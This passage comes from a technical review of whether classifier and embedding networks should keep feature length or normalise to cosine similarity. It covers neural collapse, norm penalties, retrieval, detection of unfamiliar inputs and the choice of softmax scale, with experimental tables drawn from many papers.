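With free lengths and no penalty, the same problem has no minimum, because the loss approaches zero only as the lengths go to infinity. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, proved that training still converges to neural collapse from a particular family of starting points when the number of classes is a power of two. But progress slows exponentially as the logits grow, and some starting points can leave the features near an uncollapsed saddle for an arbitrarily long time. They also found that the usual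 small random starts steer training away from these saddles, so these delays may be mostly theoretical.

It is better to compare the sphere with free lengths and a penalty, since most networks train with weight decay. Yaras and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work proved the penalised problem has no bad local minima either. The strengths of the penalties do affect the best arrangement, but the theory alone gives little reason to prefer the sphere, so the preference has to rest on experiments.

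Their clearest demonstration is a toy problem with 100 classes and two-dimensional features. With free lengths, the optimiser reached a loss of 1.63 and classified 49.9% of the examples correctly. With everything on the unit circle, the loss was 3.84 and the accuracy was 100%. A loss of 3.84 corresponds to a probability of about 2% on the right class, which can still be higher than the probability of each of the other 99 classes. Free lengths clearly lowered the loss here but made the angles worse, although two dimensions for 100 classes is an extreme setting that the theorem does not cover.

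They then trained real networks on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs without altering the images, and compared normalised features with free features under weight and feature decay. Normalisation raised test accuracy from 55.3% to 58.6% for ResNet-18 and from 48.9% to 56.4% for ResNet-50. These accuracies are low for CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 probably did worse than the smaller ResNet-18 because it had not finished training. On a reduced training set of 3,000 images, the normalised ResNet-50 passed 90% training accuracy within 100 epochs, while the free one was still far behind. The gains may therefore come mainly from faster training. They also depend on details, since the learned cosine head that Shalev and colleagues trained, also at a scale of 1, did far worse.

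### Normalising a network after training

If direction carries nearly everything a classifier needs, removing the lengths from a trained network should do little harm. Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, tested this on nine networks that others had trained on ImageNet. They normalised the features and the class vectors, without retraining, and measured accuracy on the 1,000-class validation set.

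| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Both normalised (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 2.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 1.7 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 1.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 0.4 |

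Within each family, the larger network lost less. Seo and colleagues also offered the informal explanation that a vector with d entries has one degree of freedom for its length and d−1 for its direction, so length is a tiny share of the total when d is large. But this count doesn't measure how much each degree of freedom matters. Length alone can decide between two classes, as the earlier example with unequal class vectors showed.

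More recent networks behave the same way. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, tested five image networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes. They kept only the class vectors of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and assigned each image to the class whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. Accuracy was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points lower than with the full linear head. For the convolutional network ConvNeXt, it fell from 83.29% to 82.67%.

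They also tested whether the class vectors capture the meaning of the classes. For one network, they checked whether each class had the same nearest neighbours among the class vectors as among text representations of the class names. They found that the class vectors matched the text better than averages of up to 50 images per class did. They suggested neural collapse as a possible reason why a class vector works as a typical example of its class, but warned that the theory assumes balanced classes, zero training error and no more classes than feature entries, conditions that large-scale training does not meet.

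Without biases, dividing a feature by its length cannot reorder the classes, so the accuracy lost in these tests comes from ignoring differences in length between class vectors and from dropping any biases. The tests therefore show only that a classifier loses little accuracy without unequal class-vector lengths. They also count somewhat against removing magnitude, because all these networks learned good angles while their lengths were unconstrained.

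### Penalising long features

A penalty keeps length in the loss but discourages long features. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, added γ|h|² to the cross-entropy loss, with a large γ. In the two-class example with a gap of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the total loss is lowest at a length of about 2.2, where it is 0.64. Beyond that length, the penalty grows faster than the cross-entropy falls. Widening the gap to 0.5 brings the lowest total down to 0.28, so better angles become the main way to reduce the loss.

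They applied the penalty to an extra low-dimensional linear layer just before the classifier and trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To measure class separation, they divided each feature's distance from the nearest other class's mean by its distance from its own class's mean.

| Training method | Separation, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Separation, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
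|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1.9 | 94.50 | 1.2 | 77.22 |
| CosFace | 3.7 | 94.56 | 3.7 | 76.89 |
| ArcFace | 5.5 | 94.64 | 4.9 | 77.29 |
| Extra layer with strong penalty | 299 | 94.98 | 195 | 77.96 |

The penalty made the separation more than 150 times greater but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Applying the penalty directly to the network's usual features, without the extra layer, produced a separation of only 6.3 on CIFAR-100 and an accuracy of 76.88%, slightly below ordinary training.

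The penalty also made all the features nearly the same length. On CIFAR-10 the lengths varied by about 1% around their mean, compared with 36% for ordinary softmax. With ArcFace they varied by 55%, because its loss ignores length and so doesn't even it out.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli reported a far larger gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change to an image that altered the network's answer grew from 1.3% to 59% of the image's magnitude. That is a suspiciously large change for a classifier to withstand. They searched for these changes with DeepFool, which follows the network's gradients and can miss smaller changes if collapse has left those gradients close to zero.

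If long features hinder collapse, shortening them by hand should make it happen sooner. Rupa (2026) tested this in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* with a plain network that had five hidden layers and was trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The network trained for 200 epochs on cross-entropy, then switched to squared error with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The features of each class collapsed during the second phase, and the average feature length fell from about 27 early in training to about 1.06 at collapse.

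Rupa then multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 before the second phase, so that the features started at a length of 4.9 or 48.7 instead of 16.2. All three versions collapsed at nearly the same length, between 1.05 and 1.10. The rescaled versions collapsed at epoch 317 on average and the unchanged one at epoch 287, a difference within the noise. The loss and weight decay therefore determine both the length and the collapse, and short features do not cause collapse.

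The length at collapse varied by less than 8% between runs of the same network on the same dataset. A tenfold change in weight decay altered when collapse happened but not the length at collapse. The length depended on the combination of network and dataset, ranging from 0.9 for the plain network on CIFAR-10 to 5.9 for a ResNet-20 on MNIST. A calculation in the unconstrained features model gives √((K−1)/K), or 0.95 for ten classes, if weight decay is small. This is close to the length of about 1.05 for the plain network on MNIST, but the calculation does not explain why the ResNet differs.

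One result favours the critics of magnitude. When Rupa trained the same plain network on cross-entropy alone, its features still had lengths between 11 and 25 after 600 epochs and had not collapsed, although the network had classified the training images almost perfectly since epoch 20. A longer feature always improves cross-entropy, whereas squared error is lowest at a finite length. But the two losses differ in other ways too, so length may not fully explain the result. On CIFAR-100 the procedure did not produce collapse at all.

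### Training images and new images

All this theory concerns the features of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* separates collapse on the training set from two kinds of collapse on new images. In the weak kind, the features of every new image land on one of the class points, though possibly the wrong one, while in the strong kind they always land on the right one. Strong collapse would mean good generalisation, but it would have to hold at every size of training set, so a network trained on ten images would need to classify all others as well as possible. In the experiments, a ResNet-18 collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. Larger training sets made the test features cluster more tightly and the training features less tightly.

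Some evidence still links tighter features to better generalisation. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Yaras and colleagues, the normalised networks had both higher test accuracy and tighter test features, although four networks are too few to show which caused which. To explain delayed generalisation, Sakamoto and Sato, whose work Rupa discusses, derived a generalisation bound from the tightening of each class's features.

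The unconstrained features model has no inputs, so it cannot show whether a network will generalise. It predicts the same collapse whether the labels are right or wrong. Yaras and colleagues confirmed this when they trained normalised ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Wide enough networks fitted the labels perfectly, and widening them further brought their features closer to collapse. These networks cannot usefully predict the labels of new images, so good angles on training images cannot be sufficient for generalisation.

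Models trained on huge datasets often train for less than one full pass over the data and never fit their training set, yet they can generalise as well as models that do. They never reach the late phase of training on which the slow-margin argument and the collapse theorems depend, so that phase is not necessary for good generalisation.

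## The case for keeping feature magnitude

Lengthening a feature can lower the loss, but length can also reflect how much evidence an input offers. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common classes, and an image contains several independent clues, each twice as likely in class 1 as in class 2. Each clue doubles the odds in favour of class 1, so one clue makes them 2 to 1 and four make them 16 to 1. The gap between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so it is four times as wide with four clues as with one. If every clue adds the same vector to the feature h, four clues produce a feature four times as long as one clue does, pointing in the same direction, so dividing h by its length removes the information about how many clues the image contains.

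A cosine head ignores feature length, so it gives two images the same probabilities if their features have the same direction. Suppose a sharp photograph has a feature of length 20 and a blurred one has a feature of length 5 in the same direction, with a cosine 0.3 higher for the right class than for the only other class. With class vectors of length 1, a linear head gives the right class 99.8% for the sharp photograph and 82% for the blurred one. A cosine head with a scale of 10 gives it 95% for both.

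Ordinary training doesn't force a network to count clues like this, and longer features lower the loss whenever the right class is ahead. So the view depends on what feature length measures in trained networks. Word vectors give it some support. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) found that, among the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of English texts, proper nouns and other nouns had the longest vectors. These words often carry the important information, and their long vectors count for more when a model represents a sentence by averaging its word vectors.

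### What cosine training leaves in the lengths

A cosine loss does not depend on feature length, so any information in the feature lengths of a cosine-trained network is a by-product of training. Draganov and colleagues argue that these lengths contain a lot of information. Each gradient step on a cosine loss lengthens a feature, and the most common kinds of training input produce the most steps. Familiar inputs should therefore end up with long features and unexpected ones with short features.

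They first checked this in a simulation, where a two-layer network learned to separate points from four classes. Features in crowded regions ended up longer than isolated ones. When the first class supplied about half the points, the second a quarter and so on, the more common classes had longer features on average.

Real images gave the same pattern. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. New CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter features than the training images did on average, and images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had much shorter ones. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the shorter features. They also sorted the features into 20 groups by length and classified each image by its nearest neighbours, using only cosine similarity. Accuracy rose steadily with feature length on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class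 subset of ImageNet.

The comparison with human labels best fits the idea that feature magnitude reflects the evidence in an image. About 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they agreed more on images with longer features. Their agreement depends on how clear an image is, not on how many gradient steps a network took.

Feature magnitude also affects the speed of learning, because longer features change direction more slowly. Draganov and colleagues simulated 500 pairs of features under a cosine loss and found that large magnitudes delayed convergence far more than wide starting angles did.

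These two roles conflict when some classes are rare. Draganov and colleagues think imbalance spreads out the feature lengths and destabilises training. Starting the network with short features raised SimSiam's accuracy from 47.0% to 61.7% on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, and SimCLR's from 42.6% to 61.6% on a collection of flower photographs. Feature length can therefore be informative even when there is a strong case for controlling it during training.

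The explanation from accumulated steps is exact only under narrow conditions. Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, studied recommendation systems, which keep one vector per catalogue item much as a classifier keeps one per class. Each step is guaranteed to lengthen an item's vector if the item has its own vector, the loss uses only cosines and the optimiser moves the vector straight along its current gradient. Momentum, Adam, weight decay and layers shared between items each remove the guarantee. A network's features always come from shared layers, so the proof does not cover them. In small tests with such layers, only about 20% of the steps were within ten degrees of perpendicular to the vector they moved.

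A larger experiment gave the explanation more support. Atamaniuk gave each item its own vector, added the output of a shared network that read the item's description, and trained on film and book ratings. Vector length was unrelated to an item's popularity at the start, but by the end the correlation was 0.47 for films and 0.40 for books. Popular items had received more updates, but not larger ones. Atamaniuk then cancelled the immediate lengthening from each update of an item's own vector. When the system ranked items by inner product, the share of users' later choices that it placed in its top 100 fell from 19.9% to 16.4% for films and from 4.0% to 3.2% for books.

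The lengths were clearly useful, but they reflected popularity. Similarly, the length of a class vector in a classifier can reflect how common the class is. That helps if each class is as common in testing as in training, but it is unrelated to how much evidence a particular image contains.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, proved more generally that a contrastive loss built on cosines stays the same for every batch and every temperature when each feature is multiplied by a positive number, even a different one for each input. On a random batch, they multiplied the features by random factors that raised the spread of their lengths from 0.67 to 140.4, and the loss was 35.766749 before and after. The loss therefore cannot determine the lengths, which depend on the optimiser, the starting weights, the architecture and the weight decay. *Optimization Dynamics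 Imprint Semantic Specificity in Contrastive Embedding Norms* (2026) likewise traces feature lengths to the course of training, and links them to how specific an input's meaning is.

So many incidental choices affect feature length that it could easily differ from one network to the next. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured the feature lengths of 5,000 photographs in six pretrained networks, most of them versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Photographs with close neighbours tended to have longer features, as Draganov and colleagues would predict, but the correlation between length and distance to the neighbours ranged from −0.66 in one network to −0.09 in another. The average correlation between two networks' rankings of the photographs by feature length was only 0.18, which is low for a quantity that is supposed to measure the evidence in the photograph itself.

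### Normalising one side

Cosine similarity normalises both vectors in a comparison, while the inner product normalises neither. Feng and Watanabe also tested normalising only one vector in text search, either the query, which keeps the document's length, or the document, which keeps the query's. They trained three models on questions and passages from the search engine Bing and tested them on other collections. Of these, BEIR is a mixed set of search tasks and BRIGHT contains questions that need reasoning. Contriever and RetroMAE were already search models or close to it, while Qwen3-0.6B was a general language model. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

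| Model and test | Both normalised (cosine) | Query only | Document only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 40.1 |
| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3, BEIR | 44.8 | 21.1 | 45.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3, BRIGHT | 11.1 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 0.1 |

Cosine did worse than at least one alternative in every row. With Contriever, the gains carried over to a system that answered questions using the retrieved documents. Normalising only the query raised the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA from 32.3% to 40.2%.

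The "document only" column needs a different explanation from the others because a query's length never changes the ranking. This option orders documents exactly as cosine does, so its advantage must come from training, where the length gives each query its own scale. Feng and Watanabe confirmed this by testing every model with both kinds of score. Models trained with normalised documents and unnormalised queries beat cosine-trained models by 1.6 to 3.3 points even when documents were ranked by cosine.

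The magnitude of document embeddings affects the ranking, but it was less reliable. Contriever, trained with the query normalised, scored 33.4 when the ranking used document magnitudes and 27.3 when it ignored them. Qwen3 did not learn useful magnitudes, and using them made its results much worse. Randomly initialised models mostly did best with cosine. On BEIR, for instance, such a Contriever scored 24.4 with cosine and between 13.4 and 21.1 with the other three similarity functions. Magnitude seems to help only when a network already has reasonable directions.

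Feng and Watanabe propose a rule for when to keep feature magnitude. They call a task functionally symmetric if the training loss and the test together treat the two inputs being compared as interchangeable, and they predict that cosine will do best on such tasks. Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is symmetric by definition. On this task, Contriever's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.788 using cosine and 0.784 using the inner product. Normalising only one of the two sentences cut the correlation to about 0.4, because the score then depended on which sentence came first. On another symmetric task, filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph, cosine did best in 14 of 16 settings, and Euclidean distance, which is also symmetric, did best in the other two.

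For asymmetric tasks, the rule predicts that keeping a vector's length will help, and it did in all three tasks tested: text search, recommendation and classification from a few examples. In recommendation on a million film ratings, cosine scored 4.61 at a scale of 30, while the inner product scored 5.35 and normalising only the items scored 5.33. Length did not help at a scale of 10, the lowest tested, where cosine did equally well. Normalising only the items ranks films exactly as cosine does, so most of this gain again came from training.

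A second rule is meant to choose which side to normalise. It computes the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the training objective is to small changes in the vectors, and divides the matrix's largest eigenvalue by its smallest. The option with the smaller ratio should train more smoothly and perform better. The rule identified the better option for all three search models, though random guessing would do so one time in eight. The margins were also small. For Contriever, the base-10 logarithms of the two ratios were 3.83 and 3.84.

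Feng and Watanabe's last proposal divides each vector by its length raised to a power between 0 and 1, which the model learns during training. They call this a safe default, and it scored close to the best for Contriever and RetroMAE. However, the powers started at 0.5 and ended between 0.499 and 0.503, so the experiment effectively tested half-normalisation. The method was not safe with Qwen3 and the larger training set, where it scored 19.3 on BEIR, against 44.8 for cosine.

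### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that may meet inputs from outside its training classes needs a score for how familiar each one is. Researchers judge these scores by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. Some scores look at the features, for example at the distance to the nearest training features. Others use the logits. The simplest is the largest softmax probability, and the energy score is

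ln[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

which is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. Without biases, the logits are proportional to the feature's length, so a short feature produces a low energy.

Ordinary training lengthens the features of familiar images because that lowers their loss. Unfamiliar images match the network's learned patterns less closely, so their features tend to stay shorter. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) measured this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, defining a feature's length as its distance from the centre of all the features.

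| Images | Length relative to training images | Highest cosine with a class average |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Unfamiliar but similar | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar and very different | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The directions differ too. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the largest logit, which is 0.96 for the training images, 0.60 for the similar images and 0.53 for the very different ones. The lower cosine accounts for more of this fall than the shorter length does. A head uses length measured from the origin, and by that measure the gap was even smaller, with averages of 5.93 for unfamiliar images and 6.25 for familiar ones.

 

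Two earlier methods show that a network can detect unfamiliar inputs without a training loss that rewards longer features. LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides the logit vector by its length during training. In a head without biases, lengthening a feature scales every logit by the same factor, so after the division it no longer lowers the loss. In 2023 Noh and colleagues trained classifiers with a cosine-based softmax loss, which ignores feature length, and then combined that length with a distance-based score to detect unfamiliar inputs.

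GEODE instead shapes the lengths during training, in four steps:

1. Create artificial unfamiliar features by shuffling each entry of h among the images in a batch.
2. Find the highest cosine, c, between each artificial feature and any class average.
3. Penalise the feature for departing from a target length of 0.2c²r, where r is the average length of real features. An artificial feature with c = 0.9 gets a target of 0.16r, and one with c = 0.3 gets 0.018r.
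4. On CIFAR-10 only, also penalise real features that are shorter than r.

Training still uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss alongside these penalties. The target depends on c so that artificial features near a class keep some of their length, which protects scores based on distances between features. Abrahao tested the result on unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, the harder kind to detect.

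| Training images | Method | Largest probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 89.7 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | GEODE | 90.3 | 92.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 78.6 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEODE | 81.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |

LogitNorm removed the reward for length but still improved the energy score on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, and GEODE improved it by 4.7. On CIFAR-100, where all three networks trained for 400 epochs, GEODE's lead over ordinary training was about the size of the variation between runs, and LogitNorm did worse than ordinary training. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, GEODE was about a point behind ordinary training on both logit scores, and LogitNorm's energy score fell to 29.7. Abrahao attributes this to weaker neural collapse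 when there are many classes. Training on real unfamiliar images helped more than training on GEODE's artificial ones, with an energy score of 93.4 on CIFAR-10, and combining the two raised it to 95.3.

GEODE did not improve a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 either. Abrahao attributes this partly to LayerNorm, which such networks apply just before the classifier. It rescales each feature vector, removing most of the variation in length. Consistent with this, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that feature lengths varied by only 2% around their mean in DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images and ends in a LayerNorm, compared with 4% to 7% in the other five networks.

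Ahnouch and Elaachak also tested raw length as a detector, treating one image collection as familiar and five others as unfamiliar. With CLIP, the AUROC was 15.9% when COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, was the familiar set, and 76.9% when CIFAR-100 was. A score well below 50% means the images are ranked backwards, so neither greater nor smaller length works as a sign of familiarity in both settings. With DINOv2, the figures were 36.7% and 50.8%. A likely reason is that neither network was trained specifically on the set treated as familiar. Length may reflect what the network has seen before, which need not match what the user means by familiar.

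Ahnouch and Elaachak got far better results with a different length, which they measured after subtracting the average feature and rescaling the features so that they varied equally in every direction. This score reached 89.5% to 97.4% in the same four settings. The original lengths contributed little, because normalising every feature first still gave 85.3% to 97.3%. In these networks, most of the evidence that an image is unfamiliar is in the direction of its feature.

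Some systems deliberately use a feature's direction to identify the class and its length to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026) trains a network to label every pixel of an image and flag objects of unknown classes. One loss pulls each pixel's normalised feature towards the direction of its class. Another acts on the raw lengths of the same features, pushing those of known pixels above a chosen length and those of unknown pixels towards zero. The length then serves as the score for unfamiliarity.

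### Image quality in face recognition

Length plays a similar role in face recognition, where poor photographs tend to produce short features. MagFace (2021) makes the margin larger for longer features and adds a loss term that rewards length. Clear faces that lie close to their class vector end up with long features, so length also serves as a measure of image quality. AdaFace (2022) uses length only to choose the margin. A feature that is short compared with the rest of its batch gets ArcFace's margin, and one of average length gets CosFace's. This puts less emphasis on hard images when their quality is poor, since some of them may be unrecognisable.

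Both methods still compare two faces by cosine similarity, so feature length is not part of the score that decides whether they match. Length does affect how the network learns, and a system can use it to reject a poor photograph.

### From informative lengths to a better head

Feature lengths can therefore be informative even when the loss ignored them, as it did in the networks that Draganov and colleagues studied, which were all trained on cosines. This weakens the argument for a head that uses length, because a cosine head divides by length only at the last step, and a detector or quality check can still use it. Keeping length in the head needs a separate justification, namely that the head classifies better or gives better probabilities.

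Without biases, a feature's length never changes the winning class, so it can improve accuracy only by changing what the network learns. The best evidence that it does comes from Feng and Watanabe's few-example experiments. They trained a small two-layer network on frozen CLIP features and classified each image by comparing its feature with the average feature of a few examples from each class. Accuracy was 73.10% when they normalised the class averages but not the image's feature, 72.45% with Euclidean distance, the usual choice for this method, and 69.02% with cosine. Normalising only the class averages was best in six of seven settings. With DINOv2 features, the accuracies were 90.17%, 88.54% and 86.01%, in the same order, and normalising only the class averages was best in three of four settings.

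Like SphereFace, this setup uses unit-length class vectors and leaves feature length free, but it has no margin. Feng and Watanabe also found that training that kept some length information beat cosine training in 26 of 28 runs, even when classes were assigned by cosine at test time. So the four-point gain is evidence for letting each image set its own scale during training, but it is little help in deciding whether length measures evidence.

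Knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, offers weaker support. *Improving Knowledge Distillation via Regularizing Feature Norm and Direction* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that small networks produce shorter features than large ones. It adds a loss term that lengthens the small network's features and turns them towards the large network's class averages. A ResNet-18 learning from a ResNet-50 improved from 71.35% to 72.53% on ImageNet. Because the term changes both length and direction, the gain cannot be attributed to length alone. The term also stops rewarding length once a feature is as long as the large network's.

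The order of training may matter more than the final choice of score. *PACE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted a small vision-language model to produce vectors for search, question answering and classification. Training on inner products from the start was unstable and did worse than training on cosine. In matched pairs, the cosine had a correlation of −0.78 with the logarithm of the product of the two vectors' lengths, so pairs with worse angles tended to have longer vectors, which is the shortcut that critics of magnitude describe.

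To fix this, they trained on cosines first and then switched to inner products, which weakened the correlation to −0.11. The average score over 36 tasks was 59.0, compared with 57.2 when the second stage kept the cosine. Reversing the two stages lowered the average by 2.9 points. Switching to inner products raised the retrieval score from 54.3 to 57.4, but the classification score only from 52.1 to 52.3. The classification tasks also ranked candidate labels by inner product, so the lengths of the label vectors could have changed the answers there too.

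## The case that the scale matters most

A cosine head replaces all the lengths in the logits with a single number, the scale s. On the third view, this scale affects what a network learns more than the choice between keeping and removing lengths does. Many papers report it as a temperature, τ = 1/s, so a temperature of 0.1 is a scale of 10. Chen and colleagues lost probe accuracy when they halved the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05, which doubled the scale from 10 to 20.

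### When the loss stops pulling

Late in training, a feature is usually close to a right angle with every class vector but its own. If all those other cosines are zero, the loss of one image depends only on the scale, the number of classes K and the cosine z with the correct class:

loss = −s·z + ln(exp(s·z) + K − 1)

*Temperature in Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (Kobayashi, 2025) uses this simplified loss to explain why different scales produce different features. The table takes K = 1,000 and z = 0.7, which corresponds to a feature 46 degrees from its class vector. Its last column shows how fast the loss falls as z rises, which equals s times the total probability on the wrong classes.

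| Scale | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Pull on the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.65 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.0008 | 0.017 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At a scale of 60, the loss on this image is already close to zero, although its feature is still 46 degrees from the weight vector of its class. At a scale of 10, training continues to move the feature towards that vector.

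The formula also roughly predicts what the final angle between features and their class vectors should be. With 1,000 classes, the correct class reaches a probability of 99% when s·z is 11.5, so it reaches that probability at a wider angle when the scale is larger. Kobayashi trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at several fixed scales and measured the average angle between validation images and their class vectors.

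| Scale | Angle at which the formula gives 99% | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 31° |
| 20 | 55° | 53° |
| 30 | 67° | 63° |
| 40 | 73° | 69° |
| 60 | 79° | 74° |

At scales of 20 and above, the predicted angle is within five degrees of the measured angle, which is good for a formula that uses no information about the network.

A scale can also be too small. As s approaches 0, every class probability approaches 1/K, and the gradient pushes a feature towards its own class vector and away from the average of all class vectors. A badly placed feature then gets the same push as a well placed one. Kobayashi gives this as the reason very small scales fail to train useful features.

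### Choosing the scale from the angles

People usually find the scale by trial and error. Kobayashi instead estimates it separately for each image at each training step:

1. Take a candidate scale and compute the image's softmax probabilities.
2. Average the normalised class vectors, weighting each by its probability.
3. Measure the squared distance between this average and the normalised feature.
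4. Repeat for 20 candidates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.14 to 148, and keep the one with the smallest distance.

The chosen scale then goes into the loss as a constant, so gradient descent never adjusts it. Kobayashi chooses the scale using a similarity between two optimisation problems. Softmax probabilities are the weights that maximise the average cosine between the feature and the class vectors, with a bonus for spreading the weights out. The weights that best rebuild the feature from the class vectors solve almost the same problem, but with a different bonus. Kobayashi therefore puts the softmax probabilities into the second problem and adjusts the scale until they fit.

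The choice also improves the gradient. Each step moves a feature in the direction of its own class vector minus the weighted average of the class vectors. If that average is close to the feature, the step points from the feature toward its class vector.

In a simplified case, the class vectors are at right angles to each other, and the feature has a cosine of z with its own class vector and 0 with the others. With many classes, the method minimises the distance by choosing a scale that gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly z. For 1,000 classes, a cosine of 0.2 gives a scale of about 28 and a cosine of 0.8 gives about 10. The estimated scale should therefore start high and fall as the features improve, as it did in Kobayashi's training runs.

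On ImageNet, the least-squares method did better than three other automatic ones.

| How training set the scale | Final scale | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb from directional statistics | 65,525 | 3.36 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Learned by gradient descent | 120.8 | 75.51 |
| Least squares | 12.83 | 77.27 |

The rule of thumb and maximum likelihood both model the feature with a probability distribution on the sphere, centred on the class vectors. When the feature had 2,048 entries, one method produced a very large scale and the other a very small one.

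The learned scale is the most instructive failure. It scored 1.6 points below an ordinary linear head, which reached 77.12%. Once a network classifies most training images correctly, raising s lowers the loss just as lengthening the features would, so normalisation alone does not prevent the network from lowering its loss this way.

### Accuracy barely depends on the scale

Kobayashi compared the estimated scale with fixed ones on four datasets. Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

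| Head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95.56 | 79.07 | 83.03 | 77.12 |
| Cosine, s = 1 | 86.19 | 23.07 | 31.01 | 17.48 |
| Cosine, s = 5 | 95.39 | 78.86 | 83.07 | 68.95 |
| Cosine, s = 10 | 95.57 | 78.99 | 83.34 | 77.09 |
| Cosine, s = 20 | 95.64 | 78.42 | 83.24 | 77.76 |
| Cosine, s = 40 | 95.85 | 78.70 | 82.45 | 77.52 |
| Cosine, s = 60 | 95.61 | 78.24 | 82.22 | 76.88 |
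| Cosine, estimated scale | 95.49 | 78.26 | 83.27 | 77.27 |
| Cosine, twice the estimate | 95.54 | 78.57 | 83.44 | 77.81 |

The estimates were 5.39, 11.17, 8.30 and 12.83, in column order. Kobayashi treats the estimate as a lower bound and finds that accuracy is best roughly between the estimate and twice its value. That holds on Food-101 and ImageNet, but accuracy was best at more than seven times the estimate on CIFAR-10 and slightly below it on CIFAR-100.

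The best cosine head beat the linear head by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on Food-101, but no cosine head beat the linear head on CIFAR-100. Choosing the best of ten cosine heads by test score biases the comparison slightly in their favour. Varying the scale between 10 and 60 changed accuracy by only about one point on any dataset.

Researchers disagree about what sets the best scale. Koromilas and colleagues found that the best temperature falls as the number of classes grows, so the best scale rises. The smallest workable scale and Kobayashi's estimates also rise with the number of classes.

 

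Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, argue instead that the number of entries in the feature determines the best temperature, with a correction for the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. The two accounts may describe different heads. Hasegawa and Sakai put batch normalisation, which standardises each entry across a batch, directly before the output layer. If each entry has a variance of 1, a feature with d entries has a length of about √d, or 23 for 512 entries and 45 for 2,048, so the logits grow with d and the temperature has to offset this. Cosine heads remove this dependence on d because they normalise the feature's length.

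### Similar accuracy, different features

Networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet had very different features. Kobayashi measured the features' rank, the number of independent directions in which they vary, and then trained linear probes on other datasets, including CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species.

| Head | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Angle to own class vector | Rank | CUB-200, linear probe (%) | CUB-200, fine-tuned (%) |
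|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.12 | 65° | 887 | 69.05 | 80.17 |
| Cosine, s = 10 | 77.09 | 31° | 1,052 | 47.13 | 79.76 |
| Cosine, s = 20 | 77.76 | 53° | 1,806 | 62.89 | 80.64 |
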